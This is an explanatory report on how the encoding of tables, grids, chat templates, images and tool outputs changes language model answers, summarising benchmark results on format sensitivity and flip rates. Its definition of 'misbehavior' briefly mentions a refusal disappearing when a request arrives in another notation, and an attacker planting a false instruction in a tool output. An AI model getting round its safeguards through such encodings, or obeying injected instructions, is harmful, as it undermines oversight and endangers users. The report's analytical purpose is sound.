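# How the Encoding of Tables, Grids, Code and Images Changes What AI Models Do

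## How structured data becomes a sequence of tokens

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is usually a piece of a word, a few digits or some punctuation, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Much of what people give these models does not start out as a sequence of tokens. A table has rows and columns, a cell in a grid has neighbours on four sides, and a photograph has no text. Other software must first convert this material into a single sequence of tokens. For structured data such as tables and grids, engineers call this step serialization and the notation, such as JSON, HTML or CSV, the input format.

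The same structured data can be converted into tokens in many ways, and a model's answers can depend on which one is used. In their survey of research on tables, *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*, Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025) found that many test sets use whichever representation was most convenient.

### From characters to tokens

The tokenizer, a fixed program that runs before the model, splits the input into tokens. Most current tokenizers are based on byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary from frequency counts alone. Karim, Ragab Hassen and Batatia (2025), in *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training*, trace it to a data compression method that Philip Gage introduced in 1994 and machine translation researchers adopted in 2016.

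*Tokenization algorithms*, a page from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for language models, shows how a tokenizer builds its vocabulary from a small training text. The text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The tokenizer starts with single letters and counts every pair of neighbours. "u" and "g" appear together 20 times, "u" and "n" 16 times, and "h" and "u" 15 times. The most frequent pair becomes a new token, "ug", and the tokenizer counts again, treating "ug" as one symbol. The next merge produces "un", and the one after that joins "h" and "ug" into "hug". Merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers set beforehand. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that size was 50,257 tokens, made up of 256 byte values, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker.

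The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges it has learned, without regard to meaning or grammar. After the three merges above, "hugs" becomes "hug" and "s", while "bug", which was not in the training text, becomes "b" and "ug". The splits also differ between models. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) reports that even Llama 3 and Llama 4, two generations of Meta's open models, share less than half of their vocabulary.

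A space can change how text is split into tokens because many tokenizers split just before each space and keep the space as the first character of the next token. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives " at" and " the" as examples of such tokens. The same word can therefore have one vocabulary entry for when it follows a space and another for when it follows a comma. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) describes this duplication as a known problem and notes that modern models have seldom adopted the proposed fixes. In code, one tokenizer that Li and colleagues examined splits ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", but splits ". factorial" into "." and " factorial". A compiler splits code by grammar, so "x+1" gives three units however the programmer spaces it.

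Capital letters have a similar effect. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, ran the same words through the tokenizers of several model families. All of them kept "running" as one token. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 split "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", Mistral split it into three pieces, and Gemma 2 kept it whole. Numbers also split unevenly. In the examples in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 127 is one token, while 677 and 804 are two each. So in a column of three-digit figures, some cells may take one token and others two.

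Most strings can also be split into tokens in more than one way. For example, "hugs" could be "hug" and "s", or "h", "ug" and "s", or four single letters, although a byte-pair tokenizer normally produces only one of these. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) gives models the same string split in different ways, so any difference in the output must come from the split. Tests that add spaces or capitals also change the string itself, which makes their results harder to interpret.

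### Position and attention

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. A step called attention then adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The model compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token, and gives more weight to the earlier tokens whose keys match the query better.

This comparison also has to reflect word order. Most leading models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates the query at position i and the key at position j by angles proportional to i and j. If R(t) stands for the rotation at position t, the match is

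R(i)q · R(j)k = q · R(j − i)k

so position enters the match only through j − i, the number of tokens between the two. A line break is one more token in the count. Nothing in the arithmetic marks two tokens as belonging to the same column.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task with no difficult content, repeating a string exactly. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on a substantial share of strings that were well within their length limits. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer or more repetitive. To copy the tenth item of a list, a model must look back by a distance that depends on the list's length. Wen and colleagues argue that models partly avoid calculating this distance by finding an earlier place where the last few tokens were the same and copying what came next. A repetitive string has many such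 places, so the model can copy from the wrong one.

The architecture does not rule out exact copying. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer model with standard position encodings cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols, but that a two-layer model with RoPE can copy much longer ones. They conclude that training steers models away from the reliable method. When they gave each token a row and column number based on the line breaks, one-layer models trained on strings of up to 100 symbols copied perfectly at up to a thousand times that length. Those models were small and trained only to copy. The strings given to the frontier models were repetitive by design, but tables and grids are also full of repetition.

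Dillitzer and colleagues found that a surface feature, unusual capitalisation, can also draw a model's attention to a phrase, even when it leaves the number of tokens unchanged. More attention did not reliably lead to better answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-14B scored 52.7 percent with ordinary text. It scored 61.8 percent when the researchers put the correct answer in full capitals and the rest in lower case, but only 52.9 percent when they used alternating capitals, which drew still more attention to the answer. The gain has no practical use, because the researchers had to know the right answer to mark it. A change inside the model is therefore weak evidence of a change in its behaviour, which has to be measured separately.

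### One table in three formats

Take a parts list with two rows and three columns, in which one stock figure is missing. In CSV, which separates values with commas, it looks like this:

```
part,code,stock
bolt,0071,40
nut,0085,
```

Markdown, a light notation for formatted text, draws the table with vertical bars:

```
| part | code | stock |
|---|---|---|
| bolt | 0071 | 40 |
| nut | 0085 | |
```

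JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, writes each row as a set of names and values:

```
[{"part": "bolt", "code": "0071", "stock": 40},
 {"part": "nut", "code": "0085", "stock": null}]
```

The CSV version takes 38 characters, the Markdown version 75 and the JSON version 96, counting line breaks. CSV is short because it names the columns only once. To find out what 40 refers to, a reader has to count commas and go back to the first line, which may be thousands of tokens away in a table of a thousand rows. CSV also doesn't record types. Nothing marks 0071 as a code whose leading zeros matter, and the gap after the last comma could mean an empty string, a zero or an unknown value.

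Markdown has the same weakness with column names and types. Its bars make the cells easier to tell apart, but they also put a space before "nut", which starts a line in CSV, so the tokenizer may encode the word as a different token.

In JSON the name "stock" stands right beside the value 40. Quotation marks show that 0071 is text, and "null" shows that the second figure is missing. But JSON repeats the column names in every row, so a thousand rows would need a thousand copies of each name. The repeated names also put more text between the stock figures, so a format that helps a model look up one cell could make it harder to scan a column or compare its values.

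Real tables bring further problems, such as headings that span several columns. LaTeX, a typesetting language, has a command for these headings, but Wu and colleagues point out that converting a table to other formats may lose the link between a heading and its columns.

### A grid on one line

When a grid is written row by row, vertical neighbours end up much farther apart in the sequence than horizontal ones. Suppose a grid is 64 cells wide and 64 high, and a program writes one token for each cell, followed by one separator token (a space inside the row, a line break at the end). Each row then takes up 128 tokens. A cell is 2 tokens from its neighbour to the right and 128 tokens from the cell directly below it. The first and last cells of a row are 126 tokens apart, and those of a column are 8,064 tokens apart.

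In a grid w cells wide, this layout puts horizontal neighbours 2 tokens apart and vertical neighbours 2w tokens apart. Moving one cell down therefore means moving 20 tokens ahead in a grid 10 cells wide, and 128 in the large grid. The model has to work out the right distance for each width, much as it does when copying lists of different lengths. The distances also change if the program writes out the same cells differently. Leaving out the separators inside the rows reduces the two distances in the large grid to 1 and 65. Keeping the separators but writing the grid column by column puts vertical neighbours 2 tokens apart and horizontal neighbours 128.

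This assumes one token per cell. If the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, rows may take different numbers of tokens, and the distance between vertical neighbours then varies within a grid.

Current models can easily attend to a token 128 positions away, but picking out the right cell among dozens that look the same is harder.

### Messages, images and tool results

Conversations also need serialization. An application usually stores a chat as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A chat template joins these messages into one token sequence and adds markers that show where each message begins and which role it belongs to. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One model's template puts an opening and a closing marker around each user message, while the other's puts a role marker in front of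 every message. Hugging Face warns that chat models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

For an image, the vision part of a model divides the picture into small squares of pixels, called patches, and turns each patch into one input vector. As Wen and colleagues note, vision models can give patches a height and a width coordinate, so a picture of a table keeps a layout that a string would flatten. But Wu and colleagues observe that larger tables blur at a fixed resolution. If software shrinks a 100-row table to a height of 1,000 pixels, each row has 10 pixels of height for its text.

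An agent, a model that acts in steps by calling tools, adds new material to its own input as it works. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the loop in five steps:

1. The application sends the model a request, with a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model returns a tool call, such as "get_weather" with the location Paris.
3. The application runs the matching code.
4. It sends the result back to the model in a second request.
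5. The model gives its answer or calls another tool.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, and outside code runs the tool. Whoever built the tool decides how to encode the output that is returned to the model. In OpenAI's weather example, the output is a JSON object with a temperature of "25" and the unit "C", but it can also be plain text, images or files. The tool descriptions are encoded separately. OpenAI inserts them into the system message in a syntax the model has been trained on, where they count as input tokens. The interface for Claude builds a special system prompt from them, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. An agent may call tools many times in one task, and each output it misreads can lead directly to a wrong action.

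### Five routes from encoding to behaviour

An encoding can alter what a model does by at least five routes, and each calls for a different repair.

The first problem is that a token boundary may split a meaningful unit, or one token may combine several separate items, as when three grid cells become one three-digit number. In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) prevented such merges in grid puzzles by reducing the vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64.

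Serialization can separate items that were adjacent in the original, such as a value and its column heading or two vertical neighbours in a grid. The copying experiments suggest that models are least reliable when the distance to the correct item varies and the surrounding tokens are repetitive.

Some notations are rare in the training data. In Java, `()` and `( )` mean the same thing, but Li and colleagues found about 144 million uses of the first and about 195,000 of the second on GitHub, the largest public store of code. For tables, Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which scores varied by up to 5 percent depending on how closely the format matched the training data, though the models tested are now several generations old.

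Extra length can do harm by itself, because longer inputs cost more and use up more of the model's limited input space. Franzen and colleagues kept their puzzle encoding compact partly because models tend to do worse on long inputs. Even capitalization can add length. Dillitzer and colleagues found that writing an entire input in capitals raised its token count by about 8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, and alternating capitals around a target phrase raised it by almost 23 percent.

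Finally, the encoding may lose information. Software may cut off the end of a long table, drop a heading that spans two columns, blur small print in an image or turn the code 0071 into the number 71. A better model helps little in these cases, because the answer is no longer in the input. With the other four routes, the content is still there, and a model that fails to recover it has made a perception error. One way to distinguish the two situations is to check whether a program can rebuild the original data exactly from the encoded version. If it can, no information has been lost.

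A change in encoding often affects a model through several routes at once. Adding a space between two parentheses makes the notation rarer, changes how the string is split into tokens, and may add a token. Keeping the string fixed and changing only the split removes some of this overlap, but an unusual split is also rare in training and usually produces more tokens. A single comparison of two encodings can therefore show that the encoding matters, but it will seldom show why.

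In this report, "misbehavior" means wrong answers, wrong actions or altered safety behavior caused by the encoding, such as a refusal that disappears when the same request arrives in another notation. The term implies nothing about what the model is trying to do. If an agent orders part 71 because software stripped the zeros from 0071, that counts as misbehavior, but it doesn't count if the agent read the correct part number and ordered something else anyway. The term also excludes errors caused by a false instruction that an attacker has inserted into a tool output, because the content itself has changed.

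### Flip rate and average accuracy

Comparing a model's total scores on the same test in two encodings can hide most of the encoding's effect. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in one format. In a second format, it misses 10 of those 60 but correctly answers 10 questions it had missed before. Its score is still 60, even though the outcome changed on 20 questions.

The flip rate captures this. It is the share of affected items whose correctness changes, in either direction, when only the encoding changes. If g items are gained and l items are lost among n affected items, then

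flip rate = (g + l) / n

and, over those same items,

change in accuracy = (g − l) / n

In the example, the flip rate is 20 percent even though accuracy does not change. Li and colleagues introduced the flip rate, which they call "sensitivity", because accuracy can hide such flips, and used it to test spacing and naming styles in programs. They count only the items that the change of encoding alters. If a new spacing rule alters 40 of 100 programs and 8 results flip, the flip rate is 20 percent. Counting all 100 programs would give 8 percent and make the model look more stable than it is.

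A small change in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how many individual answers changed. When Dillitzer and colleagues put all the text of MMLU-Pro into capitals, the score of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 52.7 to 51.7 percent. That one-point drop is equally consistent with a flip rate of 1 percent or 30 percent. Someone choosing a format for a large batch of similar questions may care mostly about average accuracy, but the flip rate is more informative for an agent about to take one particular action.

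Flip rates have two weaknesses. Many systems choose tokens partly at random, so some answers change even when the same input runs twice. Li and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable token. Where that is impossible, a tester can run one encoding twice and use the flips between the two runs as a baseline. Flip rates also don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which can matter for an agent because one wrong action might be a search that finds nothing while another deletes a file.

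## Tables: the same data in HTML, Markdown, JSON and CSV

Early tests found that the way a prompt presented a table could greatly change results. Wu and colleagues report that in *Table Meets LLM*, a 2024 benchmark by Sui and colleagues at Microsoft, leaving out the marks between parts of the input or changing the input's order lowered scores by up to 20 percent. In *TQA-Bench* (2024), which asks questions that span several tables, almost all models scored highest with Markdown and lowest with JSON.

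The models in those tests are now several generations old. More recent comparisons change the notation but keep the cells, questions and scoring fixed. Most find average differences of a few points or less. Much larger differences still appear for certain models and table shapes, and averages can hide them.

### Average scores across formats

*LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) compared six table formats on five models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. The formats were CSV, Markdown, HTML, LaTeX, MultiMarkdown and LTEM, the paper's own extension of Markdown. HTML, the language of web pages, puts a tag around every row and cell. Both HTML and LaTeX can specify that a cell spans several columns. MultiMarkdown, which also extends Markdown, does this with repeated bars, and LTEM marks merged cells with symbols such as `<<`.

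Kim and colleagues' main test has 1,089 synthetic tables and 4,356 questions, which involve looking up a value, counting items, comparing values, or calculating a total or average. They ran each model on the test three times in every format. They also used HiTab, a set of real tables with nested headings, and asked one question about each of 515 tables. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly after normalisation.

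| Format | Synthetic tables, % correct | HiTab, % correct | Tokens per synthetic table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTEM | 81.3 | 28.9 | 228 |
| HTML | 81.2 | 29.5 | 392 |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0 | 28.1 | 215 |
| Markdown | 81.0 | 28.5 | 217 |
| CSV | 80.8 | 26.6 | 149 |
| LaTeX | 77.7 | 29.2 | 227 |

On the synthetic tables, five of the six formats scored within half a point of each other. CSV scored 0.4 points below HTML and used 38 percent as many tokens. Accuracy depended far more on the table's structure and the type of question than on the format. With Markdown, accuracy fell from 84.5 percent on tables with a simple header row to 73.5 percent on tables with several levels of headings. Models answered about 95 percent of comparison questions correctly in most formats, but only about 53 percent of questions asking for a total or average.

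The way Kim and colleagues selected questions may have narrowed the gaps between formats. They kept a question only if two small models both reproduced the answer that GPT-5-mini had generated. This removed faulty questions, but probably also many hard ones, on which the format might have mattered more.

*TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) found similarly small gaps on harder material. The researchers wrote 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in the technical standards for mobile networks. More than a quarter of the tables in their collection have multi-level headings, and 38 percent have footnotes that qualify the values. They had each model answer every question 16 times and scored its most common answer.

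| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 27B | 81.0 | 77.6 | 79.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 1.6 |

Five of the seven models scored highest with HTML, and the two Llama models did slightly better with Markdown. But a gap of 1.6 points is only eight questions. The type of question again affected accuracy much more than the format did. Qwen3-32B correctly answered 94.7 percent of direct lookups and 62.5 percent of questions that combined several criteria.

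Two features of the design may also have favoured HTML. Ezzakri and colleagues extracted the tables as HTML and converted them to JSON and Markdown, so any conversion error would affect only those two versions. The models that screened the difficult questions received the tables in HTML and JSON, but not in Markdown. Because the majority vote hides variation between attempts, the scores are little help in estimating how often a single answer would change with the format.

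Two other comparisons found similar results. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) tests models on questions about long documents with several tables. Across its open-weight models, Markdown used 8 to 17 percent fewer tokens than HTML and scored between 0.7 points lower and 4.7 points higher. *MapTab* (2026), which tests models on metro and travel maps, compared JSON with CSV. CSV used less than half the tokens and did as well as JSON or, in some cases, better, contrary to the paper's hypothesis that JSON's explicit labels would help.

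### Large effects in single models

LaTeX's low average in the synthetic test comes almost entirely from one model. For each model, Kim and colleagues counted the answers that were correct in LTEM but wrong in LaTeX, and the reverse. The change in accuracy and the flip rate can both be calculated from these counts and the total of 13,068 answer pairs per model over three runs.

| Model | Right only in LTEM | Right only in LaTeX | Accuracy lost with LaTeX | Flip rate |
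|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2,377 | 398 | 15.1 points | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 343 | 196 | 1.1 points | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 353 | 246 | 0.8 points | 4.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 441 | 343 | 0.7 points | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 275 | 253 | 0.2 points | 4.0% |

LaTeX lowered accuracy by about 3.6 points on average across the five models, but Qwen3-235B lost four times that and the other models lost about a point or less. Gemini's accuracy barely changed, yet about one in 25 of its answers flipped. Some of those flips are probably random, but Kim and colleagues do not report how many answers flip between two runs in the same format.

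Some of Qwen's trouble with LaTeX may come from how it formats its answers rather than how it reads the tables. A model given a LaTeX table might write its answer with LaTeX commands, and an exact-match test would reject that answer even if the model had found the right cell. Averaged over the models, 2.67 percent of responses to LaTeX tables were invalid, mostly because of formatting and parsing failures, compared with 0.15 percent or less for every other format. When Kim and colleagues compared only the numbers in the answers, LaTeX was just 1.3 points behind the best format.

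Large gaps between formats can also come from chance, especially with agents. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent software with 11 models on 133 questions about a century of US Treasury bulletins. The agent could search files and the web, and run Python code. The files held tables as HTML in one set of runs and as Markdown in the other.

Seven of the 11 models scored higher with HTML, three scored higher with Markdown, and GPT-5.1 scored the same with both. But the average over all 11 was slightly higher with Markdown, at 43.5 percent against 43.1. Each question is worth 0.75 percentage points, and five of the seven models that did better with HTML did so by only one or two questions.

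The exception is Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 46.6 percent of the questions correctly with HTML and 55.6 percent with Markdown, a difference of 12 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better with Markdown, by three questions. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 all did slightly better with HTML, so doing better with Markdown is not a general trait of Claude models.

If chance alone flips the result on a share f of n questions between right and wrong, equally often in each direction, the typical gap between two runs is about √(f × n) questions. An agent makes dozens of tool calls per question, so a chance flip rate of 20 percent is plausible, which would give a typical gap of about five questions on this test. The observed gap of 12 is more than twice that, which suggests a real effect, but one gap of this size is less surprising among 11 models than it would be if only one had been tested.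 Repeated runs of Opus 4.5 in both formats would show whether the difference is real.

### Headings that some formats cannot express

In the synthetic test, using CSV or standard Markdown hardly hurt results on tables that depend on headings spanning several columns, even though neither format can mark such a span. LTEM, which can express merged cells, beat Markdown by only 0.2 to 0.5 points at every level of complexity, including the simplest tables, which have no merged cells. Markdown can approximate a merged heading by repeating its text or by alignment, and that seems to have been enough for these questions.

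On HiTab's real tables, CSV came last, 2.9 points behind HTML, while LaTeX moved up from last to second. The ranking also depends on the scoring. When Kim and colleagues compared only the numbers in the answers, LaTeX came first with 52.7 percent, CSV and Markdown tied at 51.5 percent, and LTEM fell to last with 50.4 percent.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues preserved the hierarchy of nested headings in Markdown by joining all the headings above a column into one long name, such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total". They therefore compared HTML with an adapted form of Markdown, and a plain conversion that dropped the upper headings might have done worse.

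In their tests, losing content hurt accuracy far more than changing the notation did. The bulletins were PDF files, many of them scans, and the agent depended on other software to extract the text. Average accuracy across three models was 31.1, 38.4 or 50.4 percent, depending on which of three extraction programs was used. Even the best program misread some numbers and shifted or dropped some rows.

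Once a format expresses the table's structure, the exact symbols seem to matter little. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 alternative notations for five elements of LTEM, such as `{c:2}` instead of `<<` for a cell two columns wide. There was no statistically significant difference in any of the five comparisons, which used 264 to 400 questions each.

Notation mattered much more when models had to write tables. Kim and colleagues asked three models to reconstruct the HiTab tables from plain-language descriptions, and scored the results from 0 to 1 for similarity to the originals. Tables written in HTML scored 0.913, compared with 0.749 for LaTeX and 0.549 for Markdown. A format that models read well may therefore be a poor choice when they have to write a table.

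### Rows, columns and table shape

All the formats so far write a table row by row. On some tables, writing it column by column has a far larger effect than switching between HTML and Markdown. The small parts list from the previous section would look like this, with each column name next to its values:

```
Column part: bolt | nut
Column code: 0071 | 0085
Column stock: 40 |
```

*Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on synthetic tables of 256 cells. The tables came in five shapes, from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns, with 300 tables of each shape. Each question gave a value in one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row, as in "What is the salary of the employee called Bob?" The three small models, with about 3 to 4 billion parameters each, had to answer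 without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | rows ahead by 42.3 | rows ahead by 1.3 | columns ahead by 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | rows ahead by 51.7 | rows ahead by 6.0 | columns ahead by 35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | rows ahead by 54.0 | columns ahead by 17.7 | columns ahead by 59.0 |

The wrong answers help explain the reversal. When Qwen2.5-Coder read the widest tables row by row, it picked a value from the correct row 69 percent of the time but from the correct column only 4 percent. When it read the tallest tables column by column, it picked the correct column 77 percent of the time and the correct row 7 percent. In both cases the model kept track of items that were together in the text but lost track of the dimension that required counting positions. Ma and colleagues call this pattern "relational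 locality".

Averaging over table shapes can hide the effect of writing a table by row or by column. In a second set of tables with 16 different shapes, the two orders scored 34.0 and 36.4 percent overall, a difference within the margin of error. But on tables with 4 rows and 32 columns, the column order scored 58.0 percent and the row order 8.0 percent. On tables with 32 rows and 4 columns, the row order scored 52.0 percent and the column order 21.3 percent.

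The two versions differ in more than order, because the column version puts each name beside its values, while the row version lists all the names once at the top. When Ma and colleagues wrote the table by column but kept all the names at the top, accuracy dropped to 6.0 percent. The column version's advantage on wide tables therefore depends heavily on having each name beside its values.

A further experiment tested the effect of record order. Qwen2.5-Coder was given a list of labelled records, such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=apple", and asked which value two of the groups shared. With 16 values per group, it answered 33 percent of the questions correctly when each group's records were listed together and 11 percent when the groups' records were fully mixed. Both versions contained the same records and tokens, so this is good evidence that keeping related items together helps, at least for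 a small model.

Ma and colleagues did not test stronger models, which may cope better with distant items, and they did not look inside the models for a mechanism. Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about the mechanism in *TABQAWORLD*. They examined a model's attention as it answered "How many plants are in Algeria?", which requires counting the entries for Algeria in one column. Attention was spread widely over the text versions of the table, but was more concentrated on the relevant cells when the model saw the table as an image.

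They argue that text formats such as JSON and Markdown make retrieval less reliable by separating neighbouring cells. But the attention maps only illustrate individual cases. The choice among text formats made little difference on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.2 percent with JSON, 71.2 with Markdown and 70.7 with LaTeX.

### Tables turned into sentences

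In the comparisons so far, each value has its own cell, but many real tables have a "notes" or "description" column that puts several facts in one sentence. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) tests the effect of converting a table from one form to the other.

The researchers used GPT-4o to find columns in ordinary tables that could become text and to draft sentence templates, which they corrected lightly. A program filled in the values, put the sentences into a single new column and removed the original columns. In the parts list, "code" and "stock" might become "This part has code 0071, and 40 are in stock." Every question had both versions of its table. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct.

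The researchers tested three kinds of system. Some gave the table directly to a language model. Others had a model write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and ran the query on the table. Hybrid systems combined the two methods.

| System | Method | Original table, % | Columns merged into text, % | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reads the table | 52.1 | 50.8 | 1.3 |
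| Qwen3-235B | reads the table | 38.2 | 36.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | reads the table | 45.4 | 41.9 | 3.4 |
| H-STAR | hybrid | 49.5 | 47.1 | 2.3 |
| Weaver | hybrid | 62.2 | 57.7 | 4.5 |
| Basic SQL system | writes a query | 69.1 | 38.7 | 30.5 |
| XiYan | writes a query | 69.6 | 24.1 | 45.5 |

The SQL systems were the most accurate on the original tables and lost the most accuracy when the form changed. One question asked for the ten suppliers with the highest account balance. With a balance column, a short query sorts the suppliers correctly. When the balances are written inside sentences, the figures are still in the table, but the query has no balance column to sort by, so it fails or returns the wrong result.

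Models that read the table directly lost much less, though they started from lower scores. Length hurt them more than form did. On tables of 100 rows or more, GPT-4o scored 28.9 percent on the original version and 27.1 percent on the merged one. Weaver even did better on some simple lookups when the facts were in sentences. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because sentences are closer to what language models see in training.

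*Representation Matters More Than You Think in LLM Systems*, from Megagon Labs, where two of the researchers work, presents these results as a sign that representation may be the most important design decision that developers neglect. The results support that view for systems that run queries, but much less for a language model reading the table by itself, where the loss is 1.3 to 3.4 points.

### Familiarity from training

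Researchers often use training data to explain why a model does best with a particular format. Ezzakri and colleagues suggest that most models do best with HTML because they were trained on web pages, and that Llama models were trained on more Markdown. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also point to training when discussing differences between agents. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group examined the training data or trained a model on one format to see whether its best format changed.

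Kim and colleagues trained three small models on 3,472 questions using LTEM, which the models were very unlikely to have seen before. On held-out tables, Qwen3-4B rose from 48.9 to 76.3 percent, Phi-4-mini from 53.9 to 73.7 percent, and Gemma 3 4B from 36.1 to 70.7 percent.

These are large gains, but the training taught the models the task and the expected style of answer as well as the notation. Qwen3-4B answered 81.7 percent of lookup questions correctly before training, so it could read most of the tables. Its biggest improvement was on comparison questions, from 38.3 to 89.6 percent, and practice at the task probably explains much of that. Separating the causes would require giving another group of models the same training in Markdown, then testing both groups in both formats.

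Differences between formats also seem to shrink as models improve. On MMQA, a test with questions about linked tables, Kwok and colleagues found that the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.3 percent with JSON and 34.5 with Markdown, while the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.4 and 58.4. On WikiTableQuestions, GPT-5.4 scored 87.4 percent with JSON, 87.9 with Markdown and 86.4 with LaTeX. Each test used only about 200 questions, so gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance, but the older model's 12-point gap is less likely to be.

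Opus 4.5 did much better with Markdown, but its successor did slightly better with HTML. A format chosen for one model may therefore stop being the best choice after an upgrade.

### Is there a best format?

No format is consistently best across these studies. JSON was worst in *TQA-Bench* but scored a point higher than Markdown for Qwen3-VL-8B in both tests above. LaTeX came last on Kim and colleagues' synthetic tables but second on their real ones. In *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025), writing tables as CSV significantly improved results for a Claude model and for Phi-3, significantly worsened them for DeepSeek and Gemini, and made no significant difference for the other four models.

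The choice among common formats usually seems to matter little. With a capable model and a table of moderate size, HTML, Markdown, JSON and CSV tend to score within a few points of each other, so token count can be the deciding factor. Markdown used 42 percent fewer tokens than HTML in the TeleTables test, and CSV is shorter still. HTML is worth the extra tokens if merged cells carry information that a shorter format would drop, and JSON is worth them if the types of the values matter.

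Giving a model the same table in two formats can help, but mainly when the model is weak. Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.4 percent with Markdown alone and 62.6 percent with Markdown and JSON together. Qwen3-32B gained only 0.6 points from any combination, and the table took up much more of its input.

Averages can hide large losses for a particular model or kind of table. Qwen3-235B lost 15 points with LaTeX, and the small models in Ma and colleagues' tests lost 35 to 59 points when the order in which a table was written out did not suit its shape. A developer can catch both problems by running a few hundred real questions through the model in two or three formats and scoring wide and tall tables separately. For wide tables, a version that repeats the column names beside the values is worth including. When a task needs an exact value from a clean table, Ma and colleagues recommend looking it up with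 a database query or a program instead of having the model find the cell.

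## Grids: puzzles that models misread as text

A table usually has headings that label its values, but the meaning of a cell in a puzzle grid depends on its position and its neighbours. A model that loses track of the grid's rows and columns therefore has little other information to use. Most research on how models read grids uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019.

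Each ARC puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The same hidden rule turns each input into its output, such as rotating a shape, repairing a pattern or keeping only the largest block of colour. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. Franzen and colleagues cite a study in which the average person solved 60.2 percent of the public evaluation puzzles, and 97.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one participant.

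Here is a small grid of this kind as a picture:

```
⬛🟩⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟩⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟩🟩⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛🟥
```

The usual text version replaces each colour with a digit and writes each row as a list:

```
[[0,3,0,0,0],[0,3,0,0,0],[0,3,3,0,0],[0,0,0,0,0],[0,0,0,0,2]]
```

The green L is obvious in the picture, but a reader of the text has to line up the rows to find it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that people also find the puzzles far harder as text. They suspected that models do badly on such puzzles mainly because they misperceive them, even when shown the picture.

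### Describing each picture first

To test this, Wang and colleagues split the task into two stages. First, a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, describes each image in words. It sees only one image at a time, so the description cannot state what several images have in common. Then a model receives all the images with their descriptions and works out the answer. The ordinary test, used for comparison, has one stage and no descriptions.

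The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of drawings. The drawings in one group share a concept that the other group lacks, and the solver must decide which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees a board that lights up when some objects are placed on it, and must predict what the board will do with a new combination.

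| Test | Model | Images only, % correct | With descriptions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
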